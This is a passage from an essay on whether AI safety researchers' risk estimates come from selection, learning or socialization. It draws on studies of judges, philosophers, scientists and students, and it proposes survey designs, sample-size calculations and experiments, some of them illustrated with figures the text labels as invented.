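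Judges who never attended already differed from those who did, so Ash and colleagues left them out of the main analysis. They compared judges who had just attended with judges on the same court who attended in other years. The institute admitted judges in the order they applied, and for about a decade it had more applicants than places, so some judges had to wait for a later session. This made the timing partly accidental. Courts also assign cases at random, so a judge returning from the course would receive much the same kinds of case as everyone else.

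Suppose, with invented figures, that one judge attends in 1980 and a colleague in 1984. Before 1980, the first votes against government regulators in 40% of cases and the second in 42%. Between 1981 and 1983, these shares are 58% and 44%. The estimated effect of the course is:

(58 − 40) − (44 − 42) = 16 points

The colleague's 2-point rise is an estimate of how much the first judge would have changed without the course, for example because judges in general were shifting to the right.

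| Outcome | Estimated change after the course |
|---|---|
| Economic language in written opinions | 0.3 standard deviations |
| Votes against labour and environmental regulators | 16 to 17 points |
| Prison rather than a lighter sentence | 6 points |
| Length of prison sentences | about 20% |

The first two rows draw on about 200,000 appeal cases and the others on about a million criminal sentences. Every judge in the comparison attended at some point, so differences between judges who attended and those who never did cannot explain the changes. The changes might still reflect when judges chose to attend. In most versions of the analysis, judges had already begun to vote against regulators more often in the three years before they attended, so some may have applied because their views were shifting. This trend disappears in other versions, but Ash and colleagues accept that they cannot rule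 out this explanation.

Learning and socialization are harder to separate. The rise in prison sentences was larger for non-drug crimes (8 points) than for drug crimes (4 points, not statistically significant). Some of the lecturers, including Friedman, favoured legalising drugs, so the judges may have absorbed the specific content of the lectures. But they also spent two weeks on first-name terms with the lecturers, and their families could join them at the hotel. After attending, judges appointed by Republican presidents were more likely to join the Federalist Society, a conservative legal network. The friends they made could have influenced the judges' later decisions as much as the arguments they heard.

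The evidence that trained judges influenced their colleagues has weakened as the study has developed. In an early draft, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2017) reported that judges with trained colleagues used more economic language in later opinions, and they repeated the claim for a wider audience in the LPE Project's *As If the Last 30 Years Never Happened*. But their 2024 manuscript finds little evidence of this influence.

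Training also accounts for only part of the change in the courts. Between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s, the share of conservative votes among appeal judges rose by about 20 percentage points. On the lowest of several estimates, the course made judges who attended 5 points more likely to vote conservatively in economic cases. Since 40% attended, it would have raised the overall share by 2 points. On that estimate, most of the rise had other causes, probably including new appointments.

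### Philosophers

People may well specialise in the philosophy of religion because they believe in God, whereas students rarely choose economics because of their views on charity. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, run by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 15% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards belief in God, compared with about 70% of specialists in the philosophy of religion.

To test whether the arguments for God's existence persuade those who know them best, Helen De Cruz asked philosophers of religion why they had chosen the subject and whether it had changed their beliefs. Her *Religious Beliefs and Philosophical Views* (2018) describes many whose faith had drawn them to the subject. Some had since changed their minds, either towards or away from belief. Selection on entry therefore seems to explain much of why philosophers of religion believe in God more often than other philosophers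 do, although the respondents were volunteers describing their earlier beliefs from memory.

Most people in a field can even be religious when studying it makes people less so. Suppose that 80 of 100 newcomers believe in God. During their studies, 16 of the believers lose their faith and 4 of the others gain it, which leaves 68 believers. That is far above the 15% among philosophers in general, and a survey that measured only this share would not show that the arguments had, on balance, made people less religious.

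Bourget and Chalmers repeated their survey in 2020. The share who believed in God rose to about 19%, but the new survey covered many more departments, so the rise does not show that anyone became religious. Some philosophers answered both surveys, and comparing their answers can show who changed their mind. Among all respondents, about 65% accepted the analytic–synthetic distinction in 2009 and about 62% in 2020.

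In *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000), the political philosopher G. A. Cohen used the analytic/synthetic distinction to question his own beliefs. The distinction is between sentences that are true because of what their words mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and those that are true because of how the world is, such as "some bachelors live in Leeds". Cohen had chosen in 1961 to study at Oxford rather than Harvard, and he accepted the distinction, as philosophers trained at Oxford generally did. Most of his contemporaries at Harvard rejected it, as did W. V. Quine, the most influential philosopher there. Cohen concluded that he would probably have rejected it too if he had gone to Harvard.

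He thought that students heard good reasons for the local position, rather than simply obeying their teachers, and that these reasons were more persuasive because people they knew and respected presented them in person. So a student at either university could have weighed the arguments honestly and still ended up with the view of those around him. Selection would be a better explanation if students had chosen their university partly for its views on the distinction. To check this, one would need to compare people who had offers from both universities and chose between them for unrelated reasons, such as the cost of travel.

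### Scientists after the death of a leader

The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth wins mainly because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. He was describing cohort replacement, to use the term from the surveys of AI researchers. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested a related idea in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who had died while still active with similar fields whose leaders had lived.

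After a leading scientist died, former collaborators published less in that scientist's field, while other scientists published about 8% more. The additional papers came largely from outsiders, drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited. A coming change in a field's direction doesn't cause its leader's death, so these deaths are a reasonable substitute for an experiment.

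The fields therefore changed direction mainly because different people were working in them, not because the old leader's collaborators changed their minds. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a living eminent scientist. If so, a leader can shape a field's opinions by discouraging certain people from entering, without persuading anyone already there. But the study measured publications rather than beliefs, so some newcomers may have disagreed with the dead scientist only about which questions were interesting.

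Established scientists can also change their minds in large numbers. David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond (1978) studied how British scientists responded to Darwin's theory in the decade after he published it. Age explained less than a tenth of the variation in acceptance, although Planck's idea suggests that the young would accept evolution and the old would resist.

### What carries over to AI researchers

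The 3-point gap among new students in Zurich is a poor guide to the strength of selection in AI safety. Many people take up safety work because they fear a catastrophe, and that belief is what distinguishes the field. Philosophers of religion are a closer match, and they differed from other philosophers by more than 50 points. De Cruz's results also suggest asking safety researchers whether their work has, on balance, made them more or less worried.

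The Swedish results show why the comparison group matters too. If the gap in worry between safety researchers and other AI researchers widens after people enter the two fields, safety researchers may have become more worried, or engineers who build AI products may have become less worried. In the second case, the safety field itself would have had almost no influence.

A two-week economics course seems to have changed judges more than eight weeks of debate changed the sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' project. This is not very surprising, because the sceptics had already heard and rejected the main arguments, whereas the economic approach to law was new to many judges in the 1970s. The course shifted judges' language by about half a standard deviation in the early years and by less later, when more judges already knew the ideas. Joining the AI safety field may similarly have changed people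 more in 2015, when few outsiders knew its arguments, than it does today.

A forecast about what AI will do next year turns out to be right or wrong, which makes learning easier to detect when studying AI researchers' forecasts than when studying generosity or ideology. No future event will show whether a student was right to give 7 francs to a fund, so it is hard to say whether a course that changed her decision taught her something or indoctrinated her. If people's short-term forecasts became more accurate after they joined a safety organisation, and those of similar people elsewhere did not, they would probably have learned something there. Extinction-risk estimates cannot be tested this way because nobody can score them in time. Someone could become much better at predicting benchmark results while absorbing an exaggerated view of the danger from her colleagues.

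AI also produces new evidence much faster than these other subjects. Philosophers were still divided over the analytic–synthetic distinction almost 70 years after Quine attacked it, while AI researchers moved their forecast date for HLMI 13 years earlier in 14 months. Period effects can mislead even in a slower field. In Zurich, students of all subjects became about 6 percentage points more likely to give over five semesters, twice the initial gap between economists and other students. In AI, a new model could easily change opinions more in a month than a fellowship does in a year. Before-and-after comparisons are therefore riskier than they were for students or judges, and any comparison group has to be surveyed in the same weeks as the fellows. A fellowship could create such a group by choosing between equally good applicants by lottery or by staggering their start dates.

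## Study designs that could separate the causes

To measure how much working in AI safety changes people's beliefs, we need to know what they believed beforehand and how their beliefs would have changed without it. A survey before they enter the field can record their earlier beliefs. But nobody can be both inside and outside the field at the same time, so a study has to estimate how they would have changed by looking at other people, or at the same people at another time.

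### A panel that starts before entry

A research team could recruit people before they choose a career and survey them every year, including those who go into AI safety and later leave. The first answers would show how much future safety researchers already differed from the other participants. Later answers would show how much their views changed, compared with people who started with similar views but worked elsewhere. The team could also tell whether less worried researchers were more likely to leave the field.

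The key assumption is that the people who entered would have changed as much as similar people who did not enter, had they also stayed out. It fails if people apply for safety jobs because their worry is already growing. Surveying people several times before they enter would help reveal such a trend.

The main weakness is cost. If 2% of doctoral students in machine learning later took up safety work and 60% of the panel kept answering, the team would have to recruit 7,500 students to end up with 90 safety researchers. The panel that Zhang and colleagues analysed had 49 people. Recruiting from introductory safety courses would be cheaper, because 1,000 participants would be enough if 15% went on to work in the field. But these people would already have chosen to study safety, so the team would also need a smaller survey of ordinary students to measure that earlier choice.

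The team should also ask for personal email addresses, because respondents lose their work addresses when they leave their jobs, which is when their answers become most useful.

### Admitted and narrowly rejected applicants

Rejected fellowship applicants are a more convenient comparison group, since they wanted to enter the field too. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* points out that some are near misses, rejected only for lack of places, while others need more training or have applied to the wrong programme. Only the near misses, though, are likely to resemble the fellows.

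Even near misses may start with slightly different views, so the best comparison is between the changes in the two groups. This method is called difference-in-differences. Let F be the fellows' average estimate and R that of the narrowly rejected applicants, with 0 for the survey at application and 1 for the survey a year later:

effect = (F₁ − F₀) − (R₁ − R₀)

| Invented extinction-risk estimates | At application | A year later | Change in points |
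|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 16% | 24% | 8 |
| Narrowly rejected applicants | 14% | 17% | 3 |

The estimated effect of the fellowship is 8 − 3, or 5 points. Surveying only the fellows would have given an estimate of 8, and surveying both groups only at the end of the year would have given 7.

The estimate is correct only if the fellows' average would have risen by 3 points without the fellowship, as the rejected applicants' did. An earlier survey could test this. Suppose it showed that the fellows' average rose by 2 points more than the rejected applicants' in the year before they applied. If that trend would have continued, the fellowship would account for only 3 of the 5 points. The fellows' average should include those who drop out, because otherwise the estimate will include the effect of selective exit.

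Where a single score decides who gets into a fellowship, researchers can compare applicants just above and just below the cut-off. If the pass mark is 70, applicants who scored 69 and 70 should be almost identical, so a sudden jump in later beliefs at 70 would probably come from the fellowship. This assumes that nothing else changes at the cut-off and that nobody adjusts scores to get a favourite through.

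MATS used such a cut-off in 2026 to shorten the list of applicants for mentors, but it would be of little use here. Mentors almost never picked applicants who had only just passed (MATS, 2026), so passing hardly changed a borderline applicant's chance of becoming a fellow. A better comparison would be between the roughly 120 people who received offers and the 63 or so on the waiting list, since mentors had wanted to work with people in both groups.

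Selection is also less precise than a ranking suggests. In three earlier MATS cohorts, application information explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later evaluations of their fellows. BlueDot Impact's *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* reports that 14% of applicants rated "strong yes" submitted a high-quality project, compared with 12% of the others. Applicants who narrowly miss admission may therefore be almost as able as those who are admitted.

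Accepted and rejected applicants may hold different beliefs even if the selection process is bad at predicting talent. BlueDot's interviews suggested that its "strong yes" applicants were often keener to get into AI safety, and MATS mentors favoured people who ranked AI risks in the expected order. Surveying applicants when they apply is therefore still essential.

### A lottery for places

A lottery among equally qualified applicants, like the one for Swedish university places, removes this problem. Winners and losers start at the same level, apart from chance differences, so it also doesn't matter whether researchers measure the losers' change in points or as a proportion.

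The key assumption is that losing has no effect of its own. A disappointed applicant might come to dislike the field and decide that its researchers' fears were exaggerated, which would make the fellowship appear to increase worry. The main weakness is that many losing applicants will join a similar programme instead. If 30% do, a true effect of 10 points will look like 7.

Mentors who are unwilling to choose all their fellows by lottery could use one for some of the places. The organisers of the Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship, a student course, have received over a hundred applications each semester and accepted around half. With 100 applicants, they could accept the strongest 20, reject the 20 least suitable and draw 30 names from the remaining 60. The strongest applicants would still be sure of a place, but the study would not measure how the course affects them.

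The organisers could also promise the losers a place the following semester. This would be fairer and would discourage them from going elsewhere, but the comparison would last only one semester.

### How many people a study needs

The required sample depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. Let d be that effect in standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting it with a conventional 5% significance test, each group needs:

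n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

For an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, this gives about 175 people per group. In Field's survey, 0.3 standard deviations would be 0.36 points on the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, about a fifth of the gap between safety researchers and academics. A study this size could therefore miss an effect that explained a tenth of the gap.

Asking everyone the same question beforehand reduces the number considerably. If the first and later answers have a correlation of 0.7, the first answer accounts for 0.7², or 49%, of the variation in the later one. The study then needs only 51% as many people:

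175 × (1 − 0.7²) ≈ 90 per group

This calculation uses regression to adjust the later answers for the first ones. Subtracting the first answer from the later one, as in difference-in-differences, requires about 105 respondents per group, because subtraction carries over all the noise in the first answer.

A few programmes are big enough to supply 90 fellows at once. MATS planned for 120 in summer 2026. SPAR, a remote programme that accepts part-time participants, took about 300 in one cohort, according to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. Anthropic has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025. A study of a smaller programme would have to combine several cohorts. Pivotal Research has had 129 fellows in seven cohorts, so reaching 90 would take about five. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative's *Apply now CBAI Spring Research Fellowship in AI Safety* advertised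 up to 15 places, so reaching 90 would take at least six cohorts.

The comparison group has to be large enough too. For about 120 people with MATS offers and 63 on the waiting list, the smallest reliably detectable effect would be:

2.8 × √(0.51 × (1/120 + 1/63)) ≈ 0.31 standard deviations

That is close to the target, but it requires everyone to answer both surveys. If only 70% did, the figure would rise to 0.37. MATS now runs three fellowships a year, so it could combine cohorts fairly quickly.

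Ninety people per group is too few, for two reasons. First, if 30% of lottery losers join another programme, the measured effect shrinks from 0.3 to 0.21, and the study needs 90/0.7², or about 180 people per group. Second, fellows influence each other, so their answers are not independent. If they live in houses of 15, and 5% of the remaining variation in their answers lies between houses, the variance of their average answer is 1 + 14 × 0.05, or 1.7, times as large. This alone raises the required number from 90 to about 120 per group.

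A cut-off study needs even more people, because applicants' beliefs may rise steadily with their scores, and researchers have to distinguish that slope from a jump at the cut-off. If scores are spread evenly on both sides of the cut-off and a straight line describes the slope, the study needs four times as many people as a lottery.

The practical solution for most fellowships would be to ask the same questions in the same weeks and pool the answers. This would give an average across programmes, so it could not show which programmes changed people most.

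### Researchers who change employers

An engineer who changes jobs takes her temperament and education with her but gets new colleagues. If workplaces change beliefs, her estimate should move towards the average at her new employer after she arrives. The size of the move can be expressed as:

share of gap closed = change after the move / (new employer's average − old employer's average)

For example, the average estimate might be 5% at an AI company and 25% at a safety organisation. Engineers who moved from the company to the safety organisation might average 15% just before they left and 19% a year later, while the estimates of similar colleagues who stayed did not change. The move would then account for 4 of the 20 points between the two employers. Another 10 points were there before the move, since the movers were already that far above the company's average. The remaining 6 points might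 come from slower change, or from differences between these engineers and people who joined the safety organisation earlier.

The key assumption in studying people who change employers is that they do not move because their beliefs are changing. This assumption will often be false. Jacob Coxon, for instance, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic hoping to find more emphasis on safety. Moves that people did not choose, such as when a company buys their start-up or closes their research team, would be more informative.

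Papers list their authors' employers, so a repeated survey like AI Impacts' could easily identify respondents who had changed employer, though it might not find many. If 15% of the 2,778 people who responded in 2023 answered again, and a tenth of those had moved, there would be only about 40.

### Writings from before entry

A team could compare what safety researchers say now with what they wrote before they entered the field, using dated blogs, forum posts, student essays or research proposals. These sources can go back further than any new survey, and they don't depend on memory. The comparison assumes that people wrote what they believed. Its main weakness is that most people write nothing about AI risk before they work on it, and those who do may have unusually strong opinions.

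The team should therefore start with a list of people rather than a collection of writings. It could list everyone who worked at certain safety organisations on a particular date, add a comparison group of machine-learning researchers, and search for early writings by all of them. Readers who did not know the writers' later careers could then rate how worried the writer sounded in each passage.

If 30 of 100 safety researchers had left usable writings and 24 of those 30 researchers had already been worried, the share of all 100 who had already been worried could be anywhere from 24% to 94%. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006), the economist Charles Manski recommends starting with a range like this, which requires no assumptions about the missing people, and then seeing how much plausible assumptions narrow it.

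Application forms would fill many of the gaps. The MATS risk rankings, for instance, are answers with known dates from every applicant, though they all had a reason to write what the selectors wanted.

### The reflection problem

Any of these designs might show that a year at a safety organisation raises people's estimates by 5 points, but finding out whether they learned something or absorbed their colleagues' attitudes requires other comparisons. One option is to test whether people's opinions follow those of the people around them, but the results are hard to interpret.

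Manski compares the difficulty, which he calls the reflection problem, to watching a person and their mirror image move at almost the same moment. An observer who knew nothing about optics could not tell whether the person moved the image, the image moved the person, or something else moved both. Similarly, the members of an office may agree because they influence each other, because similar people joined, or because they have all seen the same evidence.

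A simplified version of the model in Manski's *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1991) shows why more data may not help. Suppose a researcher's extinction-risk estimate, in percentage points, depends on the average in her office and on how many alarming experiments she has seen:

estimate = b × office average + c × experiments seen

Here b measures her colleagues' influence and c the influence of each experiment. Averaging over everyone in the office and rearranging gives:

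office average = c × average number of experiments seen / (1 − b)

If everyone in the office has seen the same ten experiments and answers 20%, we know only that c/(1 − b) is 2. Each experiment might add 2 points with no influence from colleagues (b = 0, c = 2), or it might add 1 point directly, with colleagues' influence on one another doubling the total (b = 0.5, c = 1). A survey of 1,000 such offices could not show which explanation is right, because both predict the same answers in every office.

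Offices whose members have seen different amounts of evidence are more useful. If a researcher answers 1 point higher than an officemate who has seen one fewer experiment, c is 1. If the office average rises by 2 points for each extra experiment its members have seen on average, b must be 0.5. This works only if the offices do not differ in other ways that affect their estimates.

Even a correct value of b would not separate learning from socialization. Manski mentions economic models in which people imitate others who are better informed, and models in which groups punish members who break their norms. Both kinds of behaviour produce a positive b, and so does one researcher telling colleagues about an experiment they have not seen.

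### Choosing friends and being influenced by them

People also choose whom they talk to, and they tend to befriend people like themselves, a tendency called homophily. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) illustrates the difficulty of identifying influence with two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Ian may have jumped because Joey inspired him. But they may have become friends because both enjoy danger, or the bridge may have been collapsing under them.

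Two friends in AI research, Anna and Ben, might share a gloomy temperament that nobody has measured. It helped bring them together, and it makes both of them more worried each year. Ben's estimate of AI risk last year is a clue to how gloomy he is and, since they are friends, to how gloomy Anna is. It will therefore predict Anna's estimate this year even if they never discuss AI. Controlling for Anna's own earlier estimate does not solve the problem, because a single answer is an imperfect measure of her temperament.

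Shalizi and Thomas prove that observational data cannot, in general, separate this kind of homophily from influence without strong assumptions. Some researchers had hoped that one-sided friendships would help. If Anna names Ben as a friend but he does not name her, he should influence her more than she influences him. Shalizi and Thomas simulated networks of 400 people who did not influence each other. In about 77% of 5,000 runs, the results still leaned in the direction that supposedly reveals influence.

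Another of their simulations produced the opposite mistake. People of two types mostly had friends of their own type. They started with random opinions and then copied their friends. Opinions soon became associated with type, although type had no direct effect on them, and the association reversed during a single run. If philosophers and engineers mostly discuss AI among themselves, copying could make one group more worried than the other, and researchers who surveyed them might wrongly attribute the difference to training.

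Researchers could separate peer influence from people's tendency to choose similar friends by measuring every trait that affects opinions, or every trait that affects the choice of friends. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) warns that such data are very expensive to collect and that existing network data are unlikely to be adequate. It also cautions that friends often share an environment. Two safety researchers may become alarmed in the same week because they attended the same talk.

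A fellowship could assign houses and desks at random so that fellows don't choose whom they live and work with. If housemates' estimates then became more alike than those of fellows in different houses, their original similarity could not explain it. The fellowship would still need to track talks and experiments that only some houses had heard about.

Organisations that cannot assign people at random could compare newcomers with their predecessors. The same team attracted both, but someone who left a month before a newcomer arrived is unlikely to have influenced her directly. If her estimate later moves closer to her current colleagues' estimates than to her predecessors', influence is a more likely explanation, provided that the team has not changed how it recruits or received important new evidence in the meantime.

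### Following friendships and opinions together

Network-and-behaviour models use repeated surveys to jointly estimate how often similar people become friends and how often friends become more similar. They can show which change came first, but Shalizi and Thomas point out that even the best of them assume the recorded traits capture everything that affects both friendships and behaviour.

A simpler study, *Formation of homophily in academic performance* (Smirnov and Thurner, 2016), followed 655 school pupils and 5,925 university students in Moscow for up to 42 months, using "likes" on a social network as a sign of friendship. An index of how closely friends' grades matched rose from 0.24 to 0.40 among the university students.

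To find out why friends' grades grew more similar, Smirnov and Thurner replaced each student's changing grades with that student's average over the whole period, so that only friendships could change. Similarity between friends rose almost as much as it had with the real grades. Friends' grades also did not significantly predict a student's next grades. Smirnov and Thurner conclude that the students changed their friends rather than their performance. In their model, students were roughly 64% to 81% more likely to choose a new friend whose grades were closer to their own than one whose grades were further away.

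Extinction-risk estimates may behave differently, because changing an opinion is easier than becoming good at mathematics. A fellowship could run the same test by asking participants three times during the programme whom they talk to and what they believe. Suppose the correlation between friends' estimates rises from 0.1 to 0.4, but only to 0.3 when the analyst uses everyone's first estimate throughout. New friendships would then account for about two thirds of the increase and changed opinions for the rest, though a talk that friends attended together could have changed those opinions as easily as conversation between them.

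### Wanting something different or knowing more

Influence can change what people want or what they think is true. Meluzzi (2024), in *The College Melting Pot*, tried to distinguish these effects among women on master's courses in Italy. The share of women who work varies greatly between Italian provinces, and the mix of provinces that a course's students come from changes somewhat by chance from year to year. Meluzzi compared different years of the same course across 1,572 programmes.

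Women earned 3.7% more after graduating if their female classmates came from provinces where women's workforce participation rate was 8.5 percentage points higher. Within a course, chance variation in that rate was typically only 1.9 points, which corresponds to about 0.8% in earnings.

Some of the influence looked like cultural transmission, meaning a change in values. Women with more classmates from high-employment provinces cared slightly less about flexible hours. Meluzzi also found signs of social learning. In a survey at the University of Bologna, first-year women from low-employment provinces put the chance that a job offer would be part-time at 58%, compared with 51% for women from other provinces. Among second-year women, the figures were 52% and 51%. But the two years were made up of different students, so a difference between the intakes could also explain the convergence.

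Meluzzi's most useful idea for AI research is a test of whether two groups influence each other. If people conform, each group should become more like the other. Women from low-employment provinces worked more after studying with women from high-employment ones, but Meluzzi found no similar effect in the other direction. She takes this as strong evidence for learning and against conformity, since women from low-employment provinces had more to learn.

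A shift in only one direction does not show that arguments changed people's minds, because people may conform to the group with higher status. If sceptical newcomers to an AI safety fellowship became worried while worried newcomers stayed worried, the sceptics might have heard good arguments, or they might have conformed because all the mentors were worried. Repeating the test in a department where the senior researchers are sceptics would help to distinguish these explanations.

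### An experiment that varies evidence and opinion separately

An experiment can separate the effects of evidence and colleagues' opinions, which usually arrive together. AI researchers would first give an extinction-risk estimate. A random half would then read a detailed report of new experiments on dangerous AI behaviour, while the other half read an unrelated report of the same length. The experimenter would also tell a random half of each group what other AI researchers believe. This could be a true survey result, such as the finding that 47% gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing extinction or disempowerment.

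| Invented average estimates afterwards | Not told others' opinions | Told others' opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated report | 6% | 8% |
| Report on AI risk | 10% | 15% |

In this example, the evidence alone adds 4 points and the opinions alone add 2. Together they add 9, which is 3 more than the sum of their separate effects. Perhaps people take an alarming report more seriously when they know others in their field are worried. A study of a real workplace, where newcomers meet the evidence and the opinions together, would record only the 9 points.

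If participants' first answers correlate at 0.7 with their later ones, 180 participants would be enough to detect an average effect of 0.3 standard deviations from either the report or the opinions. Detecting whether the two together have an effect 0.3 standard deviations larger than the sum of their separate effects would take about 720 participants, because it requires comparing four smaller groups. AI Impacts received 1,580 responses in its latest survey, so a large survey of researchers could include the experiment.

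The 4-point change is fairly clear evidence of learning, unless participants were giving the answers they thought the experimenter wanted. A second survey a month later would show whether the change lasted. The 2-point change is harder to classify. A researcher might raise her estimate because she wants to fit in, or because she reasons that so many colleagues probably have good reason to worry.

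### Private answers, short-term forecasts and leavers

Comparing private with public answers would show how much people adapt what they say. A fellowship could tell a random half of its fellows that their estimates will appear beside their names in a shared document, and promise the others anonymity. If the public answers averaged 25% and the private ones 18%, the 7-point difference would be a response to the audience. But if the private average had been 14% at the start of the fellowship, the 4-point rise could come from learning or from an attitude that fellows had absorbed and now held even in private.

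A study could use forecasts that resolve within months to test whether people follow their colleagues only when the colleagues are right. Newcomers could give probabilities for 100 events when they arrive and again three months later, before the outcomes are known. Suppose their colleagues' forecasts turn out to be better than the newcomers' original ones for 60 events and worse for the other 40. Newcomers who weigh the evidence should move further towards their colleagues on the 60, while those who just copy should move about equally far on both sets.

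This test cannot distinguish a newcomer who copies out of trust from one who copies to fit in, and it covers only questions with quick answers.

People who leave a group provide another test. Someone's estimate should fall after she leaves if her colleagues' approval was keeping it high, but it should persist if it rests on an argument she has understood. Many people leave because they have already changed their minds, so the best subjects are those whose contracts end on a date fixed in advance. Researchers could survey them on their last day and again a year later, alongside similar people who stayed.

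Neither result would be conclusive, because people forget evidence as well as social pressure, and they may keep an absorbed belief out of habit. They also join new groups. If a fellow moves from a safety organisation to an AI company and her estimate falls from 24% to 16%, she may have escaped the influence of her old colleagues, come under the influence of her new ones, or learned that the company's safeguards work better than she had thought. Comparing her with former fellows who went on to work alone would help.

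### What each cause predicts

| Cause | What studies should find | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection on entry | Future members already differ before they join; lottery winners and losers stay alike | Learning or socialization before the first survey |
| Selective exit | The average of those who stay differs from that of everyone who joined | Stayers who changed their minds after joining |
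| Period effect | Lottery winners and losers change together | Winners who pass on what they learn to losers |
| Learning from evidence | Beliefs respond to evidence, even in private, and last after people leave | Guessing what the experimenter wants; absorbed attitudes that persist |
| Deference | Beliefs follow trusted people, especially well-informed ones | A wish to resemble people with high status |
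| Socialization | Beliefs follow people whose approval matters, especially in public, and may fade after people leave | Deference to close colleagues; forgotten evidence |

The most serious overlap between learning and peer influence is that colleagues' opinions can be evidence. A newcomer who puts the risk at 10% may join 20 careful researchers who have studied it for years and whose estimates average 25%. Even if she never reads their experiments, she has good reason to raise her estimate. She could do so in private, keep the new estimate after leaving and make better forecasts as a result. She would then show nearly every sign of learning, although she had only copied her colleagues.

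A further experiment could vary how much colleagues' opinions are worth as evidence. Participants would hear from colleagues who had either examined unpublished results or read only the same article as the participants. The experimenter would independently vary whether those colleagues would see the participants' answers. Participants who treat opinions as evidence should respond mainly to what the colleagues know, while those who want approval should respond mainly to whether the colleagues will see their answers.

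In an ordinary office, the best-informed person is often also the manager who decides on promotions. If a newcomer adopts the manager's estimate, a survey would not show whether she trusted the manager's knowledge or wanted a promotion, and she might not know herself.
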